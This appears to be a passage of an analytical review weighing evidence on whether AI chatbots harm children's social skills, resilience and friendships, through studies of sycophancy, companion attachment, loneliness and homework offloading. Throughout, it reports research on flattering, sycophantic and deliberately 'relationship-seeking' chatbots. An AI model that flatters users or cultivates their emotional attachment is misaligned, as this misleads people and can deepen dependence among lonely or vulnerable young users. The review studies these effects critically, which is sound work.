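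Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. The children most attracted to a sympathetic chatbot may therefore be the ones with the most family problems to resolve. But Kim and colleagues did not test sycophancy or its effect on how children make up after a quarrel. In both conversations, the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt, and the student decided to try. A chatbot can therefore be as warm as Winthrop fears and still encourage a child to talk to the person they have fallen out with.

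Agreement is sometimes the right response. A child who complains about a parent may be upset about doing the dishes or about being hit, and a child who is being hit needs to be believed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them recognise patterns of abuse, but it also reports that users often come to depend on overly agreeable replies.

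### What young people learn from quarrels

The last step in the argument depends on whether children need conflict to learn to deal with it. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has studied teenage relationships for about 20 years and began by filming couples as they discussed jealousy. Some dismissed the subject, some immediately accused each other, and others admitted they were jealous and talked it through. Ha told the panel recorded by the Center for the Developing Adolescent that teenagers try out many small responses, see how the other person reacts and gradually settle on a "menu" of responses that they carry into later life.

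Ha's team found that the way teenagers learn to resolve conflict, set boundaries and negotiate intimacy is strongly related to the quality of their later relationships. Couples' persistent failure to resolve conflicts also predicted depression, loneliness and anxiety. Ha gave no figures on the panel, and an observational study cannot rule out, for example, that an anxious temperament causes both the bad arguments and the later depression. The findings still suggest that the Delphi panelist was right to put "recover" next to "misunderstand". Unrepaired quarrels seem to be bad for young people, so a child does not benefit just from having more quarrels.

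*Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper, applies this idea to chatbots. It argues that adolescents develop perspective-taking and conflict skills through disagreement, disappointment and compromise, and that long use of a companion that never disagrees could lead them to expect the same from friends and family. The paper limits the risk to adolescents who rely on AI heavily and almost exclusively. This limit is sensible, because a child who spends all day in a classroom will meet plenty of disagreement even if a chatbot always agrees with them in the evening. The chatbot removes practice only if the child would otherwise have gone back to the other person or talked to somebody who disagreed.

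Two experiments with adults offer some evidence on whether people become harder to deal with after a lot of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before and scored no differently on intellectual humility, which includes being open to being wrong. In a separate experiment, one flattering conversation made people expect that getting a partner, friend or relative to understand them would take more effort (an increase of 0.18 standard deviations).

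These effects on adults' satisfaction and expectations are small, but they are in the direction Winthrop predicts. The team did not observe anyone handling a disagreement. Effects on children could be larger, because children are still building the habits Ha describes, or smaller, because school forces them to keep dealing with people who annoy them.

Specialists treat the question as open. Thirty-seven researchers, clinicians, educators, technologists and youth leaders helped to list what most needs finding out for The Rithm Project's *What Don't We Know?*, including how AI use affects young people's perspective-taking and control of their emotions. Ha was one of the 37, but said on the panel that handing some of this learning to AI interferes with it. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, told the same panel that a study usually takes six or seven years from idea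 to result, while AI products change from month to month.

Ha's filming method would suit a much faster test. For a school term, researchers could give some teenagers a flattering chatbot, some a neutral one and some none, then film each of them discussing a real disagreement with a friend. Observers who did not know which group each teenager was in would rate how well they listened and whether they made up. If the argument is right, the teenagers with the flattering chatbot should do worse than both other groups, and those who used it most should do worst.

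### Using a chatbot to rehearse

A chatbot can also help a child practise a difficult conversation by playing the other person. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that simulates conflicts such as office disputes and relationship problems, and shows users other ways they could have replied. The system draws on a theory that people can argue from what each side needs, from rules and rights, or from power, and it steers users towards replies that calm the conflict.

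In the trial, 40 participants either trained with the system or studied lecture material on the same theory. Each then had to handle a conflict, without help, with a person working for the researchers. Those who had trained with the system used 67% fewer competitive strategies, the kind that escalate an argument, and twice as many cooperative ones as the others. The trial was small and the conflict was staged, but it measured how people behaved towards another person, whereas Cheng's experiments measured mainly what people said they would do.

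Practice may not be enough without feedback. In *IMBUE* (2024), 86 people recruited online practised difficult conversations from their own lives with a simulated partner. Those who also received immediate feedback improved their communication skills by 17.6% after one session, while those who only practised improved by 0.1%. A pilot of *FaciliTrain* (2026), which teaches people to lead group discussions, found about the same improvement with AI feedback as with self-practice, so feedback may matter more for some skills than for others. A sycophantic chatbot would be a poor coach for skills that depend on feedback, because it would praise both clumsy and good apologies.

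These tools were made for adults, and their results do not show that a 12-year-old would learn the same things. One app for younger users is AskElle.ai, which Elle Liemandt, a student, created to help adolescents build the skills to connect with other people. Liemandt discussed it for the panel recording but did not present a trial of whether it works. A child could also ask an ordinary chatbot to play an annoyed parent who refuses to give in about the dishes, but the child in Winthrop's example went to the chatbot for sympathy and would have to think of asking for an argument instead.

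## How AI companions could replace time with other people

A chatbot could harm a child's social skills by taking up time the child would otherwise spend with people, even if it never flattered anyone. Researchers call this displacement, and they raised the same worry about earlier communication technologies. For AI companions, the argument is that children grow attached to chatbots because they sound human. Chatbots are also easier company than friends, because they reply at any hour and the child doesn't have to do anything for them in return. Children then see less of other people and get less practice at dealing with them.

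The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) warns that the features that make companions feel supportive, such as quick replies and lasting memory, risk "crowding out real-world relational practice". It adds that the risk seems concentrated among heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated.

The argument can fail at any step. A child can be fond of a chatbot without spending much time on it, perhaps talking to it only on the bus. Another child who talks to one for an hour every evening may be giving up television rather than time with friends.

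### Why children might grow attached

The Brookings report uses the term "banal deception" for everyday design features that make software seem human. Roytburg cites chatbots that call themselves "I" and "me" as an example. In its commentary on the report, Brookings also lists a conversational tone and imitated empathy, and says they lead many young people to "confuse the algorithmic with the human".

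The argument holds even for a child who knows that a chatbot is software but still feels that it cares, although the word "confuse" suggests that children think a person is typing. Loughborough University's *The 'illusion' of social AI*, which quotes the media scholar Simone Natale, describes users who project feelings, trust and empathy onto machines that only imitate social behaviour. The report calls this closeness, with no person on the other side, "artificial intimacy".

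A chatbot's wording alone can affect how human and emotionally close it seems to children. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, children read two conversations and rated the warm chatbot 4.03 out of 5 for seeming human and 3.62 for emotional closeness, compared with 3.30 and 2.83 for the plainer one. They did not find the warm one reliably more helpful. Even the plainer chatbot scored above the midpoint for seeming human, so a reminder that AI has no feelings probably weakens that impression without removing it.

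The best evidence on the effects of regular conversation with a chatbot comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activations, the team made some versions "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Other versions were cold and formal.

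People who had the warmer versions of the chatbot felt more understood than the others did (by about 10 points out of 100) and sadder when conversations ended (by about 6 points). At first they also found the chatbot 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session this gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sadness at parting grew over the month, so they were becoming more attached to the chatbot even as its appeal faded.

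Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already warmer than neutral. This supports the idea that human-like design causes attachment, at least in adults. The 6-point difference is modest, though, and came from short daily sessions that participants had agreed to complete.

Brookings goes further in its commentary and warns of "dependencies like digital attachment disorder". Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists this as a diagnosis. The attachment disorders they list begin in early childhood and follow severe neglect. The commentary gives no source for the term, and other writers do not seem to use it.

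The nearest equivalent is the phrase "subclinical attachment disorders", from *The Attachment Economy Is Here*, a podcast episode by the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group. "Subclinical" means too mild to diagnose. Some people do become dependent on chatbots, and AIBM mentions withdrawal-like symptoms among users whose companion service shut down. But calling the problem a disorder implies that it has agreed symptoms and a known course, and nobody has established either.

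### What the surveys count

Common Sense Media ran the best-known survey of AI companions in 2025, with a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 13 to 17. According to After Babel, a newsletter by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, 72% had used an AI companion and over half used one regularly. Michael Robb, who worked on the survey, says in his slides that it included digital companions with chosen traits and role-play with fictional characters, but not homework helpers or voice assistants that only answer questions.

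"Regularly" here can mean only a few times a month. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result as more than half of teenagers using companions at least that often. A teenager who chats with a fictional character three times a month is not replacing much of their social life.

Brookings' slides also use a Common Sense Media figure for teenagers who like an AI friend at least as much as a human one. As After Babel reports it, nearly a third found chatting with AI at least as satisfying as talking to a person, including 10% who found it more satisfying, so about two-thirds of that group rated the two equally. Teenagers who find chatting with AI satisfying also may not want to do it instead of seeing a friend.

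The Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed 1,000 students, 1,000 parents and about 800 teachers. *Teens turning to AI for love and comfort* (Knutsson, 2025) reports that nearly one in five high school students in the survey say "they or someone they know" has used AI to have a romantic relationship. IBTimes UK's *Are Teens Falling in Love With AI?* gives the figure as 19% but changes the wording to "they or a friend", which is narrower. The 42% figure for mental health support, companionship or escape comes from the same survey and also includes people the students know.

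Both percentages include students who answered yes because of someone they know, so neither is a rate of use. Suppose a share *p* of students have had an AI romance, and each student would know if any of *n* other students had. If everyone answers honestly and the cases are spread at random, the share answering yes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1). The table shows the rates of use that would produce the two published results under these assumptions.

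| Other students whose AI use each student knows about | Real rate if 19% say yes (romance) | Real rate if 42% say yes (support, companionship or escape) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 42% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The real rates may be higher than those in the lower rows, because friends often share habits and some students keep a chatbot romance secret. But the romance figure fits a real rate anywhere from about one student in a hundred to one in five. The survey shows that many students have heard of such relationships.

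Newer surveys confirm that chatbots are common but don't show how often they serve as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots for any purpose. A British report quoted by UnHerd, an opinion site, found that 81% of 11- to 16-year-olds used them, 40% did so because they were lonely, and 31% described AI as similar to a friend. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* cites research in which 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds used AI chatbots.

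In Kim's American sample, 58% of the children and 52% of their parents had tried a companion platform such as Character.AI or Replika. The families came from an online research panel and may be more interested in technology than most.

A third of the British adults in Kirk's study had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If teenagers follow a similar pattern, the danger of AI replacing time with other people is mainly limited to a small minority. This fits AIBM's view that the risk is concentrated among heavy users.

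### Nearly 100 minutes a day

Roytburg's article on the Brookings report mentions "some teenagers spending nearly 100 minutes a day" with personalised chatbots but gives no source. The figure probably comes from an earlier Brookings commentary, *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*, which says that Character.AI users spent an average of 93 minutes a day with its chatbots in 2024. That average covers only one app and includes adults. A few people who chat for many hours can also raise an average well above the time most users spend.

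Some teenagers certainly spend 100 minutes a day with chatbots, so the sentence is true as written, but the figure shouldn't be taken as typical. The British report gives an average of 40 minutes for 11- to 16-year-olds. UnHerd presents all of that time as confiding in an algorithm, although some of it must be homework. Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, so the 2024 figure describes a service that children can no longer officially use in the same way.

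### Whether chatbots reduce time with people

Time children spend with a chatbot could replace sleep, schoolwork or watching videos rather than time with other people. To show that chatbots replace time with people, researchers have to measure that time as well as chatbot use.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Those who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

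Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only at the second survey, so their data cannot show which change came first. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away might then start talking to a chatbot, and would appear in the data as a heavy user who sees few people. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out. Those with higher well-being were less likely to return, as were the most intensive users. The researchers adjust for this statistically, but the adjustment cannot show what happened to everyone who left.

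Taken at face value, the paper's estimates suggest that reduced contact with people explains less than a third of the link between intensity of chatbot use and low well-being. Reduced contact accounts for −0.02 standard deviations, and the remaining part is −0.06, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The paper's abstract nonetheless attributes the link mainly to reduced contact.

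Zhang's results support the idea that attachment can grow out of ordinary use. Among the 331 people still using chatbots a year later, the number whose descriptions of the relationship involved companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used a chatbot intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later, whatever their original reason. But 108 of the 439 participants, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether. A child who is enthusiastic about an AI companion may well stop using it too.

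Experiments have so far found that AI companions replace less time with other people than the surveys suggest. Ibrahim's three-week experiment found no fall in time with others among users of the flattering chatbot. But they had only 12 sessions with it, and the result may not apply to teenagers, because an adult with a job and a partner has less freedom to change evening plans than a 14-year-old does.

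Stanford researchers surveyed 1,006 users of the companion app Replika, most of them college students. After Babel reports that 8% of them, and 13% of those in crisis, thought Replika had displaced relationships with people. These are users' own judgments, and someone who has drifted away from friends may not know whether the app was the reason. Even so, 8% is too many to dismiss, particularly if those users had few relationships to begin with.

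### Why lonely users do not prove that chatbots cause loneliness

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 90% of the Replika users were lonely, compared with 53% of other students. But companion apps attract people who want company, and the survey did not measure how lonely the users were before they downloaded Replika.

If lonely children are more likely than others to start using AI companions, that alone can create a large gap in loneliness between users and non-users. Suppose 100 of 500 children are lonely, and 40 of the lonely children and 40 of the other 400 start using AI companions. Half of the 80 users would be lonely, compared with 14% of the 420 non-users. Users would be more than three times as likely to be lonely, even though the companions had not made any child lonelier.

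Kim's team found signs of this kind of selection in children. Besides having poorer family relationships, those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots equally. These differences remained when the team controlled for whether the children had already used companion apps, so earlier use is less likely to have caused them.

Being alone may not be the main reason young people turn to chatbots. KEYT, an American television station, reported on interviews by the Rithm Project, which studies young people's relationships in the age of AI. Some interviewees used AI in place of human contact because they felt unable to take their problems to the people around them. One 24-year-old man went back to it after deciding that people had grown tired of his complaints. If this explanation is right, a teenager with plenty of friends could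 also turn to AI instead of them for some conversations, and a survey that counts friends would not detect this.

Loneliness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but not the reverse. The broader measure is probably better, so the study gives more support to the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make people lonely. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings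 of loneliness, study finds* quotes Folk and Dunn urging caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Random assignment removes the problem of selection, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

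Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this is a correlation like one from a survey. Comparisons between the randomly assigned conditions showed much less, and another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from those conditions.

The trial therefore gives little reason to think that a voice or a personal topic makes a chatbot more isolating. It cannot show whether chatbots themselves isolate people, because every participant had one. In its earlier commentary, Brookings highlights a finding that women were slightly less likely than men to socialise after four weeks. That comparison was not randomised either, because researchers cannot assign participants' sex. Brookings also acknowledges in the commentary that the chatbot may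 have attracted people who were already looking for emotional connection.

### Can a companion relieve loneliness?

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three co-authors had people spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Some chatbots posed as humans. Sasin, a business school where De Freitas gave a seminar, reports in a summary with the same title that companions eased loneliness as much as human interaction did, and more than other common technologies.

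The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer test with younger people. Researchers including Dunn assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling, although students were in a less negative mood afterward.

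The two results are compatible. In the Harvard experiment, the human partner was a stranger recruited from a website for small paid tasks, and the conversation lasted 15 minutes. Two weeks of daily texting with a first-year student could lead to friendship. A chatbot may therefore match a brief chat with a stranger but fall well short of a new acquaintance. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", meaning that it offers short-term relief but not what people need for long-term well-being.

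The Canadian experiment also suggests that a student who talks to Sam instead of texting a classmate misses a reduction in loneliness, even though Sam does no harm. A student who would otherwise write in a journal or sit idle loses nothing by talking to Sam and gets a slightly better mood. Dunn suggests that companions might be valuable for people with few chances to meet others, such as isolated elderly people.

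*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. At a follow-up four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. With groups of about 90, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, and people assigned to a companion may get less attached than those who seek one out.

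Together, the trials make it unlikely that a few weeks of moderate chatbot use makes an ordinary adult much lonelier. But none tested children or people who talk to a companion for hours a day over several years, the users Brookings is most worried about. Researchers could hardly justify assigning a lonely 13-year-old to that much use.

### "De-skilling"

The strongest claim about the last step is Winthrop's remark that heavy users of AI companions are "de-skilling" in basic human interactions. In the article that Piedmont Exedra reprinted, she presents this as a finding by researchers, but the article does not identify them or mention any test of those skills.

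Winthrop was more careful in a later interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*. She introduced the effect of companions on children's ability to take feedback with the words "what we worry about", which describes the evidence more fairly.

"De-skilling" may also be the wrong word for children, because it means losing a skill one already has, as an adult might after years of working alone. Winthrop makes this distinction about thinking in the interview, where she prefers "cognitive stunting" to "cognitive offloading" because children haven't yet developed the skills they would be handing over. The same applies to making friends. A 16-year-old could lose some of their ease with people, but an eight-year-old who talks mainly to a chatbot would be more likely to develop that ease late.

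Researchers would need different evidence to detect a loss of skill than to detect slow development. A loss should show up as a decline in the same child over time. A child who is developing slowly might still be improving, so researchers would have to compare that child with similar children. Studies of adults can provide some evidence about loss, but almost none about slow development.

The University of British Columbia experiment provides some indirect evidence about practice. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, points out that people can get a lot from a chatbot but never get to give something back. Someone who talks only to Sam gets plenty of practice at describing their own feelings but very little at noticing that another person has had a bad day. How much this matters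 depends on how much practice a child gets elsewhere, including at school.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* comes closer to measuring social difficulties. It surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots were somewhat more anxious about social interaction at the next survey, after allowing for their earlier anxiety. They were also slightly less lonely. Social anxiety is different from a lack of social skill, but anxious people tend to avoid the situations in which they would practise. The paper does not treat the link as cause and effect, since anxious students may also be more inclined to seek support from AI.

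Brookings supports its position with a June 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association, warning that manipulative design in companion software "may displace or interfere with the development of healthy real-world relationships". In the same paragraph, Brookings leaves out the "may" and says in its own words that companions are "hindering social skill development". The advisory is a good reason for parents to be careful with a lonely child who starts spending every evening with a chatbot. But it is a judgment by experts about what could happen, and it adds no measurements to the studies of adults.

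## How easy help could weaken the ability to recover from setbacks

A chatbot could affect how a child deals with trouble even if the child uses it only for homework. The report's concerns, as quoted by Michigan Public, include students' ability to "recover from setbacks". Brookings ties this to schoolwork in its commentary, arguing that students who get better grades for little effort start to expect learning to be easy. It says they then "lack opportunities to develop resilience and grit" and become less willing to struggle with hard material.

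The argument starts with a student who gets stuck on a problem. Without help, the student has to put up with the frustration, try something else, and sometimes fail and start again. A chatbot ends the frustration in seconds. After a few hundred evenings like this, the student has had little practice at being stuck and gives up sooner when no help is available. The last step of the argument is that a child who gives up easily on a hard problem also copes badly when a friend stops speaking to them.

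This treats persistence at a task, confidence in one's own work and coping with personal trouble as one ability, but a child can have one without the others. Some perfectionists will work at a problem for two hours, remain convinced that the answer is wrong, and get on well with their friends. The report discusses recovery from setbacks under the risk to social and emotional development, offloading under the risk to cognitive development, and lost confidence under the risk of dependence. None of the five headings under the social and emotional risk on Brookings' slides mentions resilience.

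### Cognitive offloading and the feedback loop

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, point out that offloading can free attention for more important work and even help people remember new material. It becomes harmful when students hand over the work that an exercise is meant to make them practice. A student who asks how to start on an equation still gets most of the practice, but one who asks for the solution gets almost none.

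The report accepts that calculators and keyboards had already taken over some of this work, but argues that AI has "turbocharged" the process. A calculator does the arithmetic after the student decides what to calculate, while a chatbot can do both and write up the answer. "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain," one student told the researchers. Brookings puts the remark on its slide about cognitive development, which fits because the student is talking about effort rather than feelings.

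*'Students can't reason'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the report's feedback loop, in which students give tasks to AI, see their grades improve and become more dependent on it. ProFuturo lists saved time and reduced frustration among the rewards. The students also practise less, so the next assignment is harder to do alone and they are more tempted to hand it over.

In *The Great Unwiring*, a podcast episode on the report, Beckermann (2026) describes a slightly different loop, the "AI flywheel effect". As AI improves, people trust its answers more and use it more, until they wonder why they would do without it. This could happen even if a student's own ability stayed the same, so growing use alone does not show that students are losing skills.

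Maier's team found something like the loop on a small scale when adults practised fractions with an AI assistant that would give the full answer if asked. People who requested one answer also requested the next about 70% of the time, unless the researchers gave them feedback on how they were using the assistant. But much of this probably reflects differences between people, because some asked for answers repeatedly while most never did. People with less confidence in their ability also asked more often, so low confidence may lead to offloading as well as result from it.

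### Why the report treats children differently from adults

In a passage quoted by fitzyhistory, the report says that professionals use AI to speed up work that "they often already know how to do", whereas for students "the situation is fundamentally reversed". An experienced accountant can usually spot a chatbot's mistake in a tax return, but a 12-year-old who has never built an argument can't tell whether a chatbot's argument is any good, and copying it won't help them find out. According to Piedmont Exedra, the report calls AI a "cognitive partner" for adults but a surrogate for most young people.

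The newsletter concludes that the younger the user, the greater the risk. Each use may be riskier for a younger child, but younger children also seem to take fewer shortcuts. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics program, between 2015 and 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are much harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31.3% relative to graph problems. It fell by 9.0% for middle school students and did not detectably change for fifth graders, who are about 10 or 11.

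College students showed a similar fall of 26.9%. In a separate set of placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised, which suggests that they were using AI rather than working faster themselves. On supervised tests, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). This is good evidence that older students hand over work to AI and learn less as a result. It is weak evidence about persistence, because a student who pastes a problem into a chatbot straight away has not tried it, found it hard and given up.

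### Do people give up sooner once the help is gone?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested persistence directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans from Prolific, a website where adults take part in studies for pay. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers and pay did not depend on the score, so anyone who pressed "skip" was choosing not to try.

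The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows results for the final three problems. Effects on skipping are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Task | People analysed | Solved (after AI / never had AI) | Skipped (after AI / never had AI) | Effect on skipping |
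|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed only people who had solved at least three of the 12 practice problems. Participants with AI could do this by copying its answers, so the analysis kept people who were bad at fractions in the AI group but excluded them from the other. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems then shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

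The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, but it came from about 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other. Averaging the second and third experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.32). AI help therefore probably makes people a little more likely to give up.

The AI sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards. The effect would be trivial if it wore off within hours, but it would be alarming if it built up over years of homework. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Instant answers may make unaided work feel slower and harder than before, and people who never work alone may not learn what they can do.

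The participants in the fraction experiments could already do basic fractions, yet they did worse after using AI. The report's distinction between adults who have a skill and children who are acquiring it may therefore be less clear than it sounds. But experiments on adults cannot show how much more or less AI would affect children.

The nearest comparable experiment with schoolchildren measured exam results instead of persistence. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high school students. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, unrestricted use of GPT-4 raised students' scores by 48% during mathematics practice but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without it.

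Other experiments found no such loss. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 without. When both groups later played unaided, those who had had help did better by a quarter of a disc on a 64-square board (0.08 standard deviations, not statistically significant). In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those with access to AI did better on a test taken without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. They also enjoyed the learning more. These results concern performance rather than recovery from setbacks, but they make it hard to argue that easy help always leaves people less capable.

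### Tools that give answers and tools that give hints

How people use the help seems to matter a great deal. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later skipped 13% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked mainly for hints or clarification skipped 5%, slightly less than the 7% skipped by people who never had AI.

However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start. Liu and colleagues found no difference between the groups on the pretest, but its problems were so easy that hardly anyone skipped them. The pretest therefore could not have shown who would give up on harder problems.

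Bastani's experiment avoids this problem because some students had a version of the chatbot that gave hints but not solutions. Maier and colleagues say this version prevented the loss on the exam, while Liu and colleagues say it partly reduced the harm. Either way, the students with hints did better than those with unrestricted access.

In Maier's own experiment, the assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. The participants were 704 British adults aged 18 to 80, some of whom had no AI. On the final test without help, those who had practised with the basic assistant got 62% right, and those who had practised alone got 65%. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the six points in Liu's second experiment. Fewer than 40% of those with the basic assistant ever requested a full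 answer, so having to ask may be enough to keep many people working.

After each problem, some participants also saw a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. They requested fewer full answers and did better on the test than participants who had AI but got no such message. When people were awarded more points for using less help, they used the assistant less often but scored no higher afterwards.

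Hints also have drawbacks. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor. Students did better on a new problem after tutoring than after reading a single ready-made hint. But one supervisor sometimes overrode the AI because the students "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the question. Frustration is supposed to give students practice at recovering from setbacks, but if they stop caring about the problem, they get practice at giving up instead.

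Children can also use hints to avoid working through a problem. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), which combines studies of tutoring software in American schools, finds that hints on request help students learn, but warns that students who are poor at managing their own work may click through the hints until they reach the answer. These may well be the children who most need practice at persisting.

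### Confidence in one's own work

According to Beckermann's account of the report, students who depend on AI may come to feel that their own work is not good enough, and become anxious when AI is unavailable. In a small pilot study of Korean undergraduates, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), participants reported anxiety and uncertainty when the researchers reduced the AI's help with their writing. Losing any familiar tool halfway through a study might have a similar effect, so the reaction does not show that AI had made them less confident writers.

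*Delegating Before Learning* (2026) suggests how relying on AI could weaken confidence. People gain confidence mainly by succeeding at something themselves. If a student lets AI write an email and gets a warm reply, the student learns that the AI writes good emails. Further successes increase the student's trust in the AI but not their confidence in their own writing.

But AI can also make people too confident. Maier and colleagues note that in Bastani's experiment, students with unrestricted ChatGPT later did worse without recognising it. A student who feels sure of passing and then fails has a bigger setback to recover from than one who expected to fail. An overconfident student would need different help from one who has lost confidence, and a teacher who simply encouraged both would make the overconfident one worse off.

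### From schoolwork to friendships

This matters for social development only if habits from schoolwork carry over to dealing with people. The report bases that link on its premise that cognitive, social and emotional abilities strengthen one another. Brookings' summary describes some thinking skills as a foundation for dealing with other people, but it names only language and executive function, which includes planning and self-control. It mentions perseverance only as something that emotional control affects, whereas the argument about homework depends on perseverance affecting emotional control.

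Liu and colleagues cite research in which the ability to persist through difficulty predicts later resilience as well as academic success. This is some evidence that persistence and resilience are connected, but it does not show that practising persistence improves resilience. A calm temperament or a supportive family could help a child both persist with fractions and keep friends. In that case, a child who no longer had to struggle through fractions would be no worse at keeping friends.

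Liu's experiments do not show the effect spreading from one school subject to another, let alone from fractions to a quarrel, which is a much bigger step. The researchers tested people on fractions after they had worked on fractions, and on reading after they had worked on reading. The same harm appeared in both subjects, but nobody used AI for fractions and then tried to read a difficult passage without it.

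Skills generally carry over more easily between similar tasks, and homework and friendship have some things in common. A child who has learned to calm down and try again after getting a sum wrong may be able to do the same after an argument. Liu's idea that instant help makes other effort feel harder could also apply to relationships. That would fit the small experimental effect described earlier, in which one flattering conversation led adults to expect that it would take more work to be understood by friends and family. But that conversation was about personal matters, and help with fractions may not have that effect.

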